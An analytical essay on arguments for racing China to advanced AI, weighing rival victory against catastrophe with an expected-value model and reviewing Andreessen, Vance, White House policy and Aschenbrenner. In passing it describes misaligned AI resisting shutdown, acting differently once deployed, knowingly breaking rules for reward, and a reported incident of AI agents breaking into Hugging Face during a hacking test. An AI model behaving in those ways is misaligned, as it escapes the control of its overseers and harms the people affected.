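# Authoritarian victory and catastrophe in writing on AI strategy since 2023

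## What the claim says and how to find the judgments behind it

Since 2023, some AI developers, investors, strategists and officials, most of them American, have argued that the United States and its allies must keep a rival government, usually China's, from dominating artificial intelligence. Many of them add, or imply, that this goal justifies some risk of disaster. The argument appears in manifestos, policy papers, essays by chief executives and government speeches, and it is a common answer to proposals for slowing AI down. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher writes that students who grasp the case for extinction risk ask why anyone is still building AI, and that the usual reply is that AI is an arms race.

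The argument concerns a country's choice between racing and holding back. A country that races tries to build the most capable AI it can before its rival does, accepting that it will have less time to make the technology safe. This risks *catastrophe*, which here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to AI. Holding back, alone or by agreement, means accepting a greater chance that the rival gets there first. This risks *rival victory*, in which an opposing government uses AI to gain lasting dominance over other countries. Every other result, from success by one's own side to stable coexistence, counts here as an *acceptable outcome*.

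Four concepts recur throughout the debate.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that it has no agreed definition and that nobody is certain it is possible. Many writers expect it to follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans across cognitive tasks, because AGI could speed up AI research.

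*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways it could arise. Designers may specify an objective badly and get what they literally asked for. Or training may reward the right behaviour without revealing which goal produced it, and the system then behaves differently once it is in use. Such a system could do harm without malice, for example by consuming resources that people need. It would also have reason to resist being switched off, since being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

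A *decisive advantage* is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate every other power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the usual reasoning, in which AI automates most labour, growth and invention accelerate, and economic superiority turns into military superiority. They observe that losing the race is much less frightening if AI gives no such advantage, because other countries may catch up.

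*Lock-in* is a political order that technology makes too secure for anyone to reform or overthrow. It is the main reason to treat a rival's victory as worse than ordinary authoritarian rule, which has ended in many countries.

### Four meanings of "unacceptable"

Writers who call rival victory unacceptable often leave open how bad they take it to be. A scale helps here. Set the value of catastrophe at 0 and the value of an acceptable outcome at 1, and let R stand for the value a writer gives to rival victory. The word "unacceptable" can then carry any of four claims:

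- Rival victory is bad. R is below 1.
- Preventing rival victory is worth some added risk of catastrophe. This is a claim about a course of action, so it depends on probabilities as well as on R.
- Rival victory is as bad as catastrophe. R is 0.
- Rival victory is worse than catastrophe. R is below 0. Offered a certainty of one or the other, the writer would take extinction or permanent loss of control. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" has this form.

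Someone can accept a risk of catastrophe to prevent a rival's victory without thinking that victory worse than catastrophe. Similarly, a patient may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying under anaesthetic to have a painful knee repaired because she thinks the pain is bad enough and the risk small enough, even though she doesn't think knee pain is worse than death.

Estimates of R vary widely. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to putting it at 1. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he imagines a world after a technological singularity, a burst of AI-driven progress that would fit millennia of advances into a few years. He argues that this world would be so rich that any ruler who is not a sadist could simply let people enjoy it, and he thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that standard. He would not reduce humanity's chance of survival to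 have one of them in charge rather than another. Someone who expects lock-in under a cruel regime will put R far lower.

Holden Karnofsky falls in between. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on Cold Takes, he treats misaligned AI as the worst outcome and places alongside it a struggle between technologically mature powers in which a totalitarian regime could entrench itself for good. In a footnote he concedes that some versions of that struggle would be worse than misaligned AI, such as one that gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering. R is therefore best read as an average over the forms rival victory could take. For example, if there is a 90% chance of a form worth 0.8 and a 10% chance of a form worth −5, R is 0.22. A writer can therefore believe that some forms of rival victory would be worse than extinction and still consider rival victory the lesser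 evil on average.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a course of action leads to catastrophe with probability *c*, to rival victory with probability *v*, and otherwise to an acceptable outcome. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

(1 − *c* − *v*) × 1 + *c* × 0 + *v* × R = 1 − *c* − *v* × (1 − R).

Work this out for racing and for holding back, and subtract. Racing has the higher expected value only if

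**added catastrophe risk < averted rival-victory risk × (1 − R).**

Added catastrophe risk is how many percentage points racing adds to the chance of catastrophe, compared with restraint. Averted rival-victory risk is how many points racing takes off the chance of rival victory. The quantity 1 − R is the value lost if the rival wins. Someone should accept up to 1 − R points of added catastrophe risk for each point of rival-victory risk averted, which is half a point if R is 0.5 and two points if R is −1.

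Two invented cases show how much the probabilities matter.

| | Catastrophe | Rival victory | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, holding back | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Case A, racing | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Case B, holding back | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Case B, racing | 30% | 10% | 60% |

In case A, racing adds 5 points of catastrophe risk and averts 20 points of rival-victory risk. If R is the value of rival victory on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and an acceptable outcome is 1, racing is better when 5 < 20 × (1 − R), which holds whenever R is below 0.75. A person could think life under the rival's dominance is far better than extinction, worth 70% of an acceptable outcome, and still favour racing. In case B, racing adds 20 points of catastrophe risk and averts 10 points of rival-victory risk. Racing is then better only when 20 < 10 × (1 − R), which requires R to be below −1. Rival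 victory would have to be worse than catastrophe by a larger margin than catastrophe is worse than an acceptable outcome.

The threshold for R falls below 0 only when racing adds more catastrophe risk than the rival-victory risk it averts, and is exactly 0 when the two are equal. The last column of the table shows the same result. In case A, racing makes an acceptable outcome more likely, so an advocate can rank catastrophe as the worst outcome and still favor racing. In case B, racing makes an acceptable outcome less likely, so an advocate of racing has to prefer extinction to the rival's rule.

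A critic therefore cannot accuse someone of preferring extinction to Chinese dominance merely because that person accepts a risk of extinction. Vividly describing the horrors of the rival's rule does not establish the case for racing either, because the two changes in probability matter just as much. Writers seldom state those changes, apart from a handful of published calculations.

An advocate also can't choose the two probabilities independently. Alexander notes that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in any way that changed the balance of power. He argues that a lead of months would be decisive only if AI began improving itself at enormous speed, which would leave its developers no time to find and fix misaligned goals. If he is right, racing would greatly reduce the risk of a rival's victory only in scenarios where it also greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. His dichotomy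 is probably too sharp, since a slower acceleration could still leave one country well ahead, but the correlation between the two effects is hard to deny.

### The 2016 race model and enmity

The term *enmity* for the quantity 1 − R comes from a mathematical model of AI races in *Racing to the precipice*. The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) and later in the journal *AI & Society* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016).

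In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by reducing safety when μ is small.

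A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The 1 and 0 are the endpoints used above, so R equals 1 − *e*.

The simplest version, in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, shows how the pressure works. Suppose a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of watching another team win is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. But if there are *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, μ at 0.5 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving enmity lowers it to 50%. With five teams at full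 enmity, it rises to 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger always falls when enmity between teams is lower or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

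Armstrong and colleagues let enmity range from 0, where a team does not care who builds the AI, to 1, where another team's success is exactly as bad as a disaster. They mention enmity above 1, where teams would prefer disaster to a rival's triumph, but set it aside as "beyond the scope" of the paper. The model therefore does not cover the view that a rival's victory is worse than catastrophe. It still produces races with very high chances of disaster, so a reckless race does not require enmity above 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper on sharing AI profits, restates the model with the same limits on enmity.

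Roussel and colleagues adapt the approach to two states deciding whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, with W between 0 and 1, and a loss of control −C. On the scale used here, R is 1 − W/(1 + C), which again cannot fall below 0. They say their model departs from the 2016 model by allowing catastrophe to be worse than losing, but any enmity below 1 in the 2016 model already implies that it is.

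Their model is more useful for what it implies about probabilities. They assume that a racing state that wins loses control of its AI 15% of the time, a figure they base on expert surveys, and that a pausing state can still win, safely but less often. Applying the break-even condition to their formulas, for two equally capable states and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, gives these results:

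| What the rival does | Added catastrophe risk | Averted rival-victory risk | Racing pays if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races whatever happens | 2.7 points | 27 points | 0.90 |
| Pauses whatever happens | 12.3 points | 31.8 points | 0.61 |
| Races only if the other state does | 15 points | 7.5 points | −1 |

Every row assumes the same technology and the same values. If the rival is racing regardless, most of the danger exists already and one's own racing adds little to it, so even a mild dislike of rival victory is enough to justify racing. If racing provokes a rival that would otherwise have paused, the argument for racing works only if rival victory is far worse than extinction. Racing does avert 7.5 points of rival victory in that row, but only because disaster strikes in some of the cases where the rival would have won. The pattern does not depend on the exact figures, which come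 from a stylised model in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their criticism of racing on this point. They reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state then scores higher by racing, whatever the other side does. They grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue that a state's own conduct influences its opponent's decision.

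### Three forms of argument

A *no-trade-off* argument holds that racing lowers the chance of catastrophe as well as the chance of rival victory. The added catastrophe risk is then zero or negative, so racing is the better choice for any R below 1. The best-known example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" argument that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a related argument that safety researchers need highly capable AI systems to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Whether these arguments succeed depends on matters of fact, such as whether the leader would actually slow down and whether the rival would speed up in response, and hardly at all on how bad rival victory would be.

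Catastrophe can also have zero deterrent effect for a bleaker reason. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. A disaster ruins both, whoever causes it, so each player faces the same loss from it whether they go first or wait. That loss cancels when a player compares the two options, so the size of the disaster deters nobody. Tan regards this as a trap and proposes liability rules and prize-sharing to escape it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap among firms, which race once the market exceeds a certain size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

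*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the leading system is ahead of safety. The firms race when this risk is low, but racing forever is no longer an equilibrium when it is high, and either pattern can persist at intermediate levels. A leader who pauses in this model gives safety time to catch up, whereas a player who waits in Tan's model faces the same danger from the other player's deployment. Neither paper settles the empirical question of which model fits the United States and China.

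A writer making a *trade-off* argument accepts that racing adds catastrophe risk but holds that rival victory is bad enough to justify it. That writer should give the reader some idea of R. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" for fear of falling behind. Whether such officials would have to think rival victory worse than catastrophe depends on how much racing lowers the chance of rival victory. If racing adds ten percentage points of catastrophe risk but cuts the chance of rival victory by 40, R need only be below 0.75, so they could still think catastrophe worse. If it cuts that chance by only five points, R must be below −1, which means they would have to think rival victory worse.

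An *absolute-priority* argument holds that no risk of catastrophe is too high if the alternative is rival victory. No finite value of R supports this. Even at R = −10, racing stops being worthwhile once it adds more than 11 points of catastrophe risk for each point of rival-victory risk it removes. The writer must either treat rival victory as infinitely bad or adopt a rule that preventing it always comes first. Tan attributes something like the first view to competitors in a race, who dismantle safeguards to gain speed when they see coming second as infinitely bad. Slogans about winning at any cost have the same form, though the people who use them may intend something weaker.

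### What the formula leaves out

The formula has only one kind of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a much lower threshold, counting any event that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable moral harm. Their list of dangers includes preventive war, since a state that expects a rival to gain world domination has a reason to attack first. A war that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors free and in control of their technology would be neither a catastrophe nor a rival victory as defined here, so the formula would absurdly give it a value of 1. Where racing makes such a war more likely, the break-even condition overstates the value of racing.

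R also depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's self-interest from the claim that it is morally right. The second claim requires that the nation's victory be much better for the world. Defeat could be almost as bad as ruin for a government but much less bad for humanity.

The formula also ignores whether outcomes can be reversed. Extinction is permanent and so, by definition, is lock-in, but a rival's lead may fade and a regime without lock-in may fall. The formula treats the decision as something a country makes once, but a country that holds back this year can race next year, whereas one that has lost control of its AI may never regain it. This gives waiting a value that the formula omits. If a lost lead is itself impossible to recover, the same reasoning favors racing. Roussel and colleagues list the one-shot race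 among the limitations of their model. They expect that in a version played over time, pausing would make sense as long as a state gained more from further safety work than from getting ahead of its opponent.

Finally, some people refuse to compare these outcomes by expected value. They may believe that no government is entitled to gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to the bet, or that a free people must never submit to tyranny, whatever the odds. Others doubt the numbers. Tan cites economists, among them Martin Weitzman, for the view that ordinary expected-utility calculations break down under deep uncertainty about catastrophe, and that strong precaution is then the right response. But a country could take precautions against either danger. It would seem to have to hold back if its rule were never to risk extinction, and to race if its rule were never to risk tyranny. If both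 courses carry some chance of both outcomes, each rule, taken literally, forbids both courses, and anyone who holds it has to compare probabilities after all.

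## Marc Andreessen, JD Vance and the White House: China's victory as the main danger

An advocate who believes that AI cannot destroy humanity can argue for racing without saying how bad a rival's victory would be. If racing adds no risk of catastrophe, it is the better choice for any R below 1, provided it makes the rival's victory at least slightly less likely. The investor Marc Andreessen argued for racing on this basis in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Vice President JD Vance and President Donald Trump have since voiced the same fear of Chinese dominance, but it is harder to tell how likely they think a catastrophe is.

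### Andreessen's 2023 essay

Andreessen discusses five common fears about AI before turning to China. The first is extinction, and he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals have drives because evolution bred them to compete for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He complains that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would recognise a danger zone. He also attacks their motives, suggesting that some want credit for the importance of their inventions and others are paid to raise the alarm, and he likens the movement to an apocalyptic cult.

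He then dismisses fears that AI will ruin society, destroy jobs or cause crippling inequality. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm, but thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with this.

Andreessen turns to China only late in his essay. He writes that its Communist Party sees AI as a way to control the population and intends to spread it wherever China supplies 5G networks, Belt and Road loans or apps such as TikTok. He concludes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the United States and the West do not. His remedy is to drive AI into the economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". In a blog summary of the essay, Wladawsky-Berger (2023) gives this part's heading as "The Risk Of Not Pursuing AI With Maximum Force And Speed". In the closing plan, which Fortune (2023) quotes,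 Andreessen wants companies, scientists and governments to take Western AI "to absolute global dominance" and adds, "We win, they lose."

Andreessen has already put the chance of extinction near zero, so he can call China the greatest risk without comparing how bad extinction and Chinese victory would be. Even if he allowed that racing adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and it lowered the risk of rival victory by ten points, racing would be better whenever R is below 0.99. The essay therefore reveals a judgment about probability, since someone could agree with all its recommendations while thinking Chinese dominance barely more than 1% worse than an acceptable outcome.

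Andreessen would probably want AI developed quickly even if China had no AI programme. He expects AI to cause perhaps the greatest economic boom in history, and he calls its development and spread a moral obligation. He argues for speed on these grounds before he mentions China, which adds urgency.

The essay contains a few hints about R. Andreessen fears that a "much darker Chinese vision" will displace the Western way of life. Fortune (2023) reported that a month later he discussed on a podcast whether AI would lead to a paradise without labour or an authoritarian hellscape. These remarks clearly put R below 1. But he never claims that Chinese dominance would be permanent, and some of his other arguments make lock-in hard to imagine. He says that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses, that open-source versions are multiplying daily, and that companies have every reason to sell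 the technology to everybody. If AI spreads like that, no country can easily keep a decisive advantage.

On a charitable reading, he means dependence on Chinese AI rather than a Chinese monopoly. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so a world that ran on Chinese systems would be subject to Chinese censorship and surveillance even if other countries knew how to build their own. This would be a serious loss of freedom, but it would be easier to escape than lock-in because a country can replace a supplier.

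Andreessen comes closest to weighing one disaster against another when he discusses a ban on AI. He says that enforcing one would take a world government that monitored every computer, and then "we would not have a society left to protect". So he rejects one form of authoritarian rule even as a means to safety. But he is comparing it with misuse by criminals and terrorists, having already set aside the risk of extinction.

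The argument therefore depends on the claim of a category error, and that claim is weak. Rendall and colleagues call it a misconception that AI must be conscious to be dangerous. Developers train AI systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, and the systems do so whether or not they experience anything. Rendall and colleagues say some systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, and cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. They also report a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

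"AI is not alive" is therefore a poor reason for putting the risk of extinction near zero, though none of this shows that extinction is likely, and a power-seeking system might be too weak to do much damage. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is fair, but it applies equally to his own confidence. A reader who thinks racing adds a substantial risk of catastrophe needs to know how bad Chinese dominance would be, and Andreessen only hints at this in the essay.

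### Vance on taking a pause

Vance opposed restrictions on AI from early in his term. At a summit in Paris in February 2025 he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, as Fortune (2025) reported. China signed the summit's joint declaration and the United States did not.

Three months later the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome, published as Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. Near the end, Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", the machine takeover of the *Terminator* films. Vance replied, "I don't know." He said part of the arms race was the question "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", and that if it didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to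 PRC-mediated AI".

Vance only raises the possibility that China would refuse to pause, and he admits that he has no answer. He doesn't say that the United States should carry on whatever happens. His position is therefore weaker than the one people often attribute to him. The word "enslaved" suggests a low R, but Douthat had set the worst case aside, so Vance was not comparing Chinese dominance with extinction. At most he implied that Chinese dominance would be bad enough to make him hesitate over a pause, even if an AI system were partly out of control.

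Vance also conceded more about the risks than Andreessen had. He was optimistic about jobs but worried about nearly everything else. He feared that teenagers would come to find chatbots more satisfying than people. He thought the world might soon have no cybersecurity, which would leave nobody's bank account safe. He also thought AI might disrupt communications through attacks in space. He said he had read the paper by an earlier guest of Douthat's. This was apparently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Douthat (2025) had asked about the danger of machine superintelligence in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. So Vance had probably read a detailed argument that people could lose control of AI. He neither endorsed nor dismissed it, and he gave no probability.

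Vance gave a more specific estimate of the American lead in an interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, reported by The Blaze. He put the lead in hardware, infrastructure and talent at "probably 12 months, maybe two years", and warned that if China caught up, the United States might never have an edge again. If his estimate is right, a pause of a few months would use up only part of the lead. Even if the United States lost its edge for good, the immediate result would be parity between two powers, which falls under stable coexistence and so counts as an acceptable outcome. For a rival victory, China would have to pull well ahead and stay there, and Vance does not argue that this would happen.

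By September 2026 Vance was speaking of "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. His unease was about certain uses of AI and people's habit of treating it as a person, so it is little evidence of what he thinks about loss of control.

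### The Action Plan and the events of September 2026

The White House set out its policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The administration describes a race for global dominance and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan relies on private companies and proposes nothing close to the "Manhattan Project" for AGI that a congressional commission had proposed in 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

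These stakes are large, but they are mostly gains the United States would make by winning. A government can want to set standards and sell its technology abroad without believing that the alternative is permanent tyranny. On this account R could be close to 1 for the world as a whole, though lower for the United States.

The plan does not address human extinction or a permanent loss of control. It comes closest when it recommends research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. The administration acknowledges that developers often cannot explain what their models do, but presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It also wants government experts to test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks and weapons development. The plan therefore supports research that would reduce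 the risk of catastrophe, but does not treat that risk as a reason to develop AI more slowly.

Andreessen may have had some influence on the administration. A guest on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast said that the administration regarded AI as a normal technology until Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026, and that Andreessen was advising it. This is one commentator's opinion, but it would explain why officials could plan for a race without saying how much danger they were prepared to accept.

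In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace, and Trump refused. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he declared (*New York Times*, 14 September, quoted by Rendall and colleagues), adding that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

Trump's slogan expresses a belief in decisive advantage, but it doesn't indicate how bad losing would be. Someone could repeat it whether they set R at 0.9 or at −10. His second claim weakens the case for haste, because the safer the American lead is, the less going faster can reduce the risk of a rival's victory, and the more of that lead the country can give up to take precautions.

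Later that month Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (CBS News, 2026) and *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) covered these statements.

Two agreements from the same week point the other way. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee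 at each company, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026) in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*.

An official could sign such agreements and still put preventing a rival's victory above everything else, as long as the safety measures did not help the rival. A company could abandon a voluntary accord if an audit was making it lose the lead, so signing one is a small concession. A channel for reporting accidents might prevent a war or a disaster without affecting the race. The agreements do suggest that the administration takes some AI dangers seriously, though auditors and incident reports are also useful against ordinary hacking.

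Chip exports are better evidence. As Rendall and colleagues note, the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. An official who thought Chinese victory incomparably worse than any other harm would not let China buy chips that could help it win. The obvious defence is that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and so preserve the American lead. If that is not the main reason, the administration is accepting a somewhat higher risk of Chinese victory in return for money or better relations. It cannot then consistently rule out accepting such a risk to make catastrophe less likely.

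How much it would give up in exchange is still unknown. A binding rule that let an auditor delay an American model while Chinese developers carried on would be much better evidence than the accord.

### From "they will not pause" to "we must not pause"

Vance's question about China has become a common reply to any proposal for a pause. It conflates the prediction that China would carry on if the United States stopped alone with the prediction that China would reject an agreement under which both stopped. The first could be true and the second false, since a government that fears being the only one to stop has a reason to seek an agreement.

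Prodan (2026), a US Air Force officer, argues along these lines in *The Code War*. He has no doubt that any pause would leave either country vulnerable to the other. He nevertheless wants them to cooperate on regulation, because he thinks neither is likely to be able to control the intelligence they are competing to build. He sees an opportunity in the current stalemate, in which China has the infrastructure but lacks the chips, while the United States has the opposite problem. The stalemate will not last if American companies sell China the chips, and Prodan does not explain how each side would check that the other was keeping its word. Rendall and colleagues treat verification as a key issue for any moratorium, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. These problems may well make a joint pause impossible, but they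 are not the reasons Vance gave.

If China would refuse both, there is a good argument against pausing that does not require taking extinction lightly. An American pause would remove only part of the danger if China is going to build dangerous AI anyway, so even a mild dislike of rival victory can justify racing, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The argument is stronger if American developers are more careful than their rivals. Handing the lead to less careful developers could make catastrophe more likely, in which case continuing would reduce the risks of both catastrophe and Chinese victory.

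This defence is strongest when China is only weeks behind. Vance considers a lead of one to two years small, but a six-month pause would use up only part of it. The defence is also weaker in the situation Douthat described, in which an AI system already seems to be getting out of control. If that system is American and China is a year behind, much of the immediate danger comes from the American system.

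| | Added catastrophe risk from continuing | Averted rival-victory risk | Continuing is better if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is weeks behind, with the same flaw in its AI | 4 points | 20 points | 0.8 |
| China is a year behind, and the pause would last six months | 20 points | 5 points | −3 |

The prediction that China will not pause is equally true in both cases, but an American pause has different effects in each. In the first case, China would soon run into the same danger, so a pause by the United States would prevent little of it and give up the American lead. In the second, the United States would have time to repair its system and would still have half its lead when it resumed, so carrying on without a pause would make sense only to someone who thought Chinese dominance far worse than extinction.

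Countries can also reduce the danger without pausing. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. They propose sharing solutions to misalignment in the same way, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The incident channel announced in September could carry such information. Rendall and colleagues also warn that talk of a race may push China into one, though they doubt that it is racing to superintelligence now. If so, the answer to Vance's question depends partly on what American officials say and do before any decision on a pause.

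## Leopold Aschenbrenner and the call for a government AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner spent a year at OpenAI working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024, after leaving the company, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicts superintelligence by about 2030 and urges the United States to build it before China does. Unlike Andreessen, who had dismissed the danger of losing control of AI, Aschenbrenner thinks failure to control it "could easily be catastrophic". He favours racing anyway, because he believes a country with a long lead has time to be careful.

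### From the Gulf War to a state project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with an *intelligence explosion*. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, millions of copies could squeeze a decade of progress into a year or less and produce superintelligence, which would then speed up weapons research in the same way. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in and at least as numerous as the coalition it faced. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the explosion is fast.

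But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, so the argument depends on superintelligence being able to disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy warhead. None of this exists, and drones that small can carry only very small batteries. Some combination of these ideas, though not all of them, would have to work so well that a leader would risk losing cities by relying on it.

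Aschenbrenner expected China to compete once its leaders grasped what was at stake, by building faster than the United States and stealing the technology it lacked. By 2024 China could make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance. In a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and he expected electricity supply to limit the largest computing clusters more than chip supply. American companies had better algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power. But he considered their security so poor that China could steal the algorithms, or copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

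A dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. Past tyrants depended on soldiers and police who might turn on them, but robots would obey, and AI systems could screen every citizen for disloyalty. In a footnote to *IIIc. Superalignment*, the chapter on controlling superintelligence, Aschenbrenner writes that authoritarians might "dominate for billions of years". Besides objecting to the values of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), he says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes.

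In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner concludes that no start-up can handle superintelligence. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would work at a secure site, with Congress paying trillions for chips and power. The government would keep out spies, provide a chain of command, decide when to slow down and enforce a non-proliferation regime on the rest of the world. The laboratories might not be nationalised outright, but instead deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join the project.

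Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, but *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, observes that he both expects the government project and calls for it. Because he recommends the project, he has to show that it beats the alternatives, which he would not have to do if he were only predicting something inevitable. The forecast is also open to doubt. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that AI may become an input to thousands of products. If so, a government could keep its weapons secret without controlling the whole AI industry, as it does with most military technology and the industries behind it. The White House's 2025 Action Plan left development to private companies, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed.

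### What Aschenbrenner could accept

Aschenbrenner writes, "If America and her allies fail to win this race, we risk it all." On its own, this sounds like an absolute-priority argument, which would accept any danger to keep China from winning, but other passages in the same chapter are hard to reconcile with that reading.

Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the CCP's intentions and that, even with superintelligence, the CCP might behave responsibly abroad and leave other countries alone. If R is the average value of all the forms a Chinese victory could take, the possibility of this mild form raises R.

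Aschenbrenner also thinks an American victory would hardly be worth having if the United States only narrowly won a close race. It would "likely be a pyrrhic victory", because the struggle would have brought the world to the brink of destroying itself. This concern suggests that he does not think beating China would justify any level of danger.

Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer a deal once it was clearly going to win. It would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs, share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accepted. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses of AI. Aschenbrenner describes the CCP's censorship, its camps for Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong at length, yet he is willing to leave it in charge of China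 as long as it does not dominate other countries.

He also does not say that such domination would be worse than destruction. He writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", which a reader could easily take to mean that Chinese victory is. But in the footnote to that sentence, he first lists new weapons of mass destruction, ruinous wars and unknown dangers, and only then warns against underrating authoritarianism. Even if he does consider Chinese victory the bigger risk, he may mean that it is more likely, not that it is worse.

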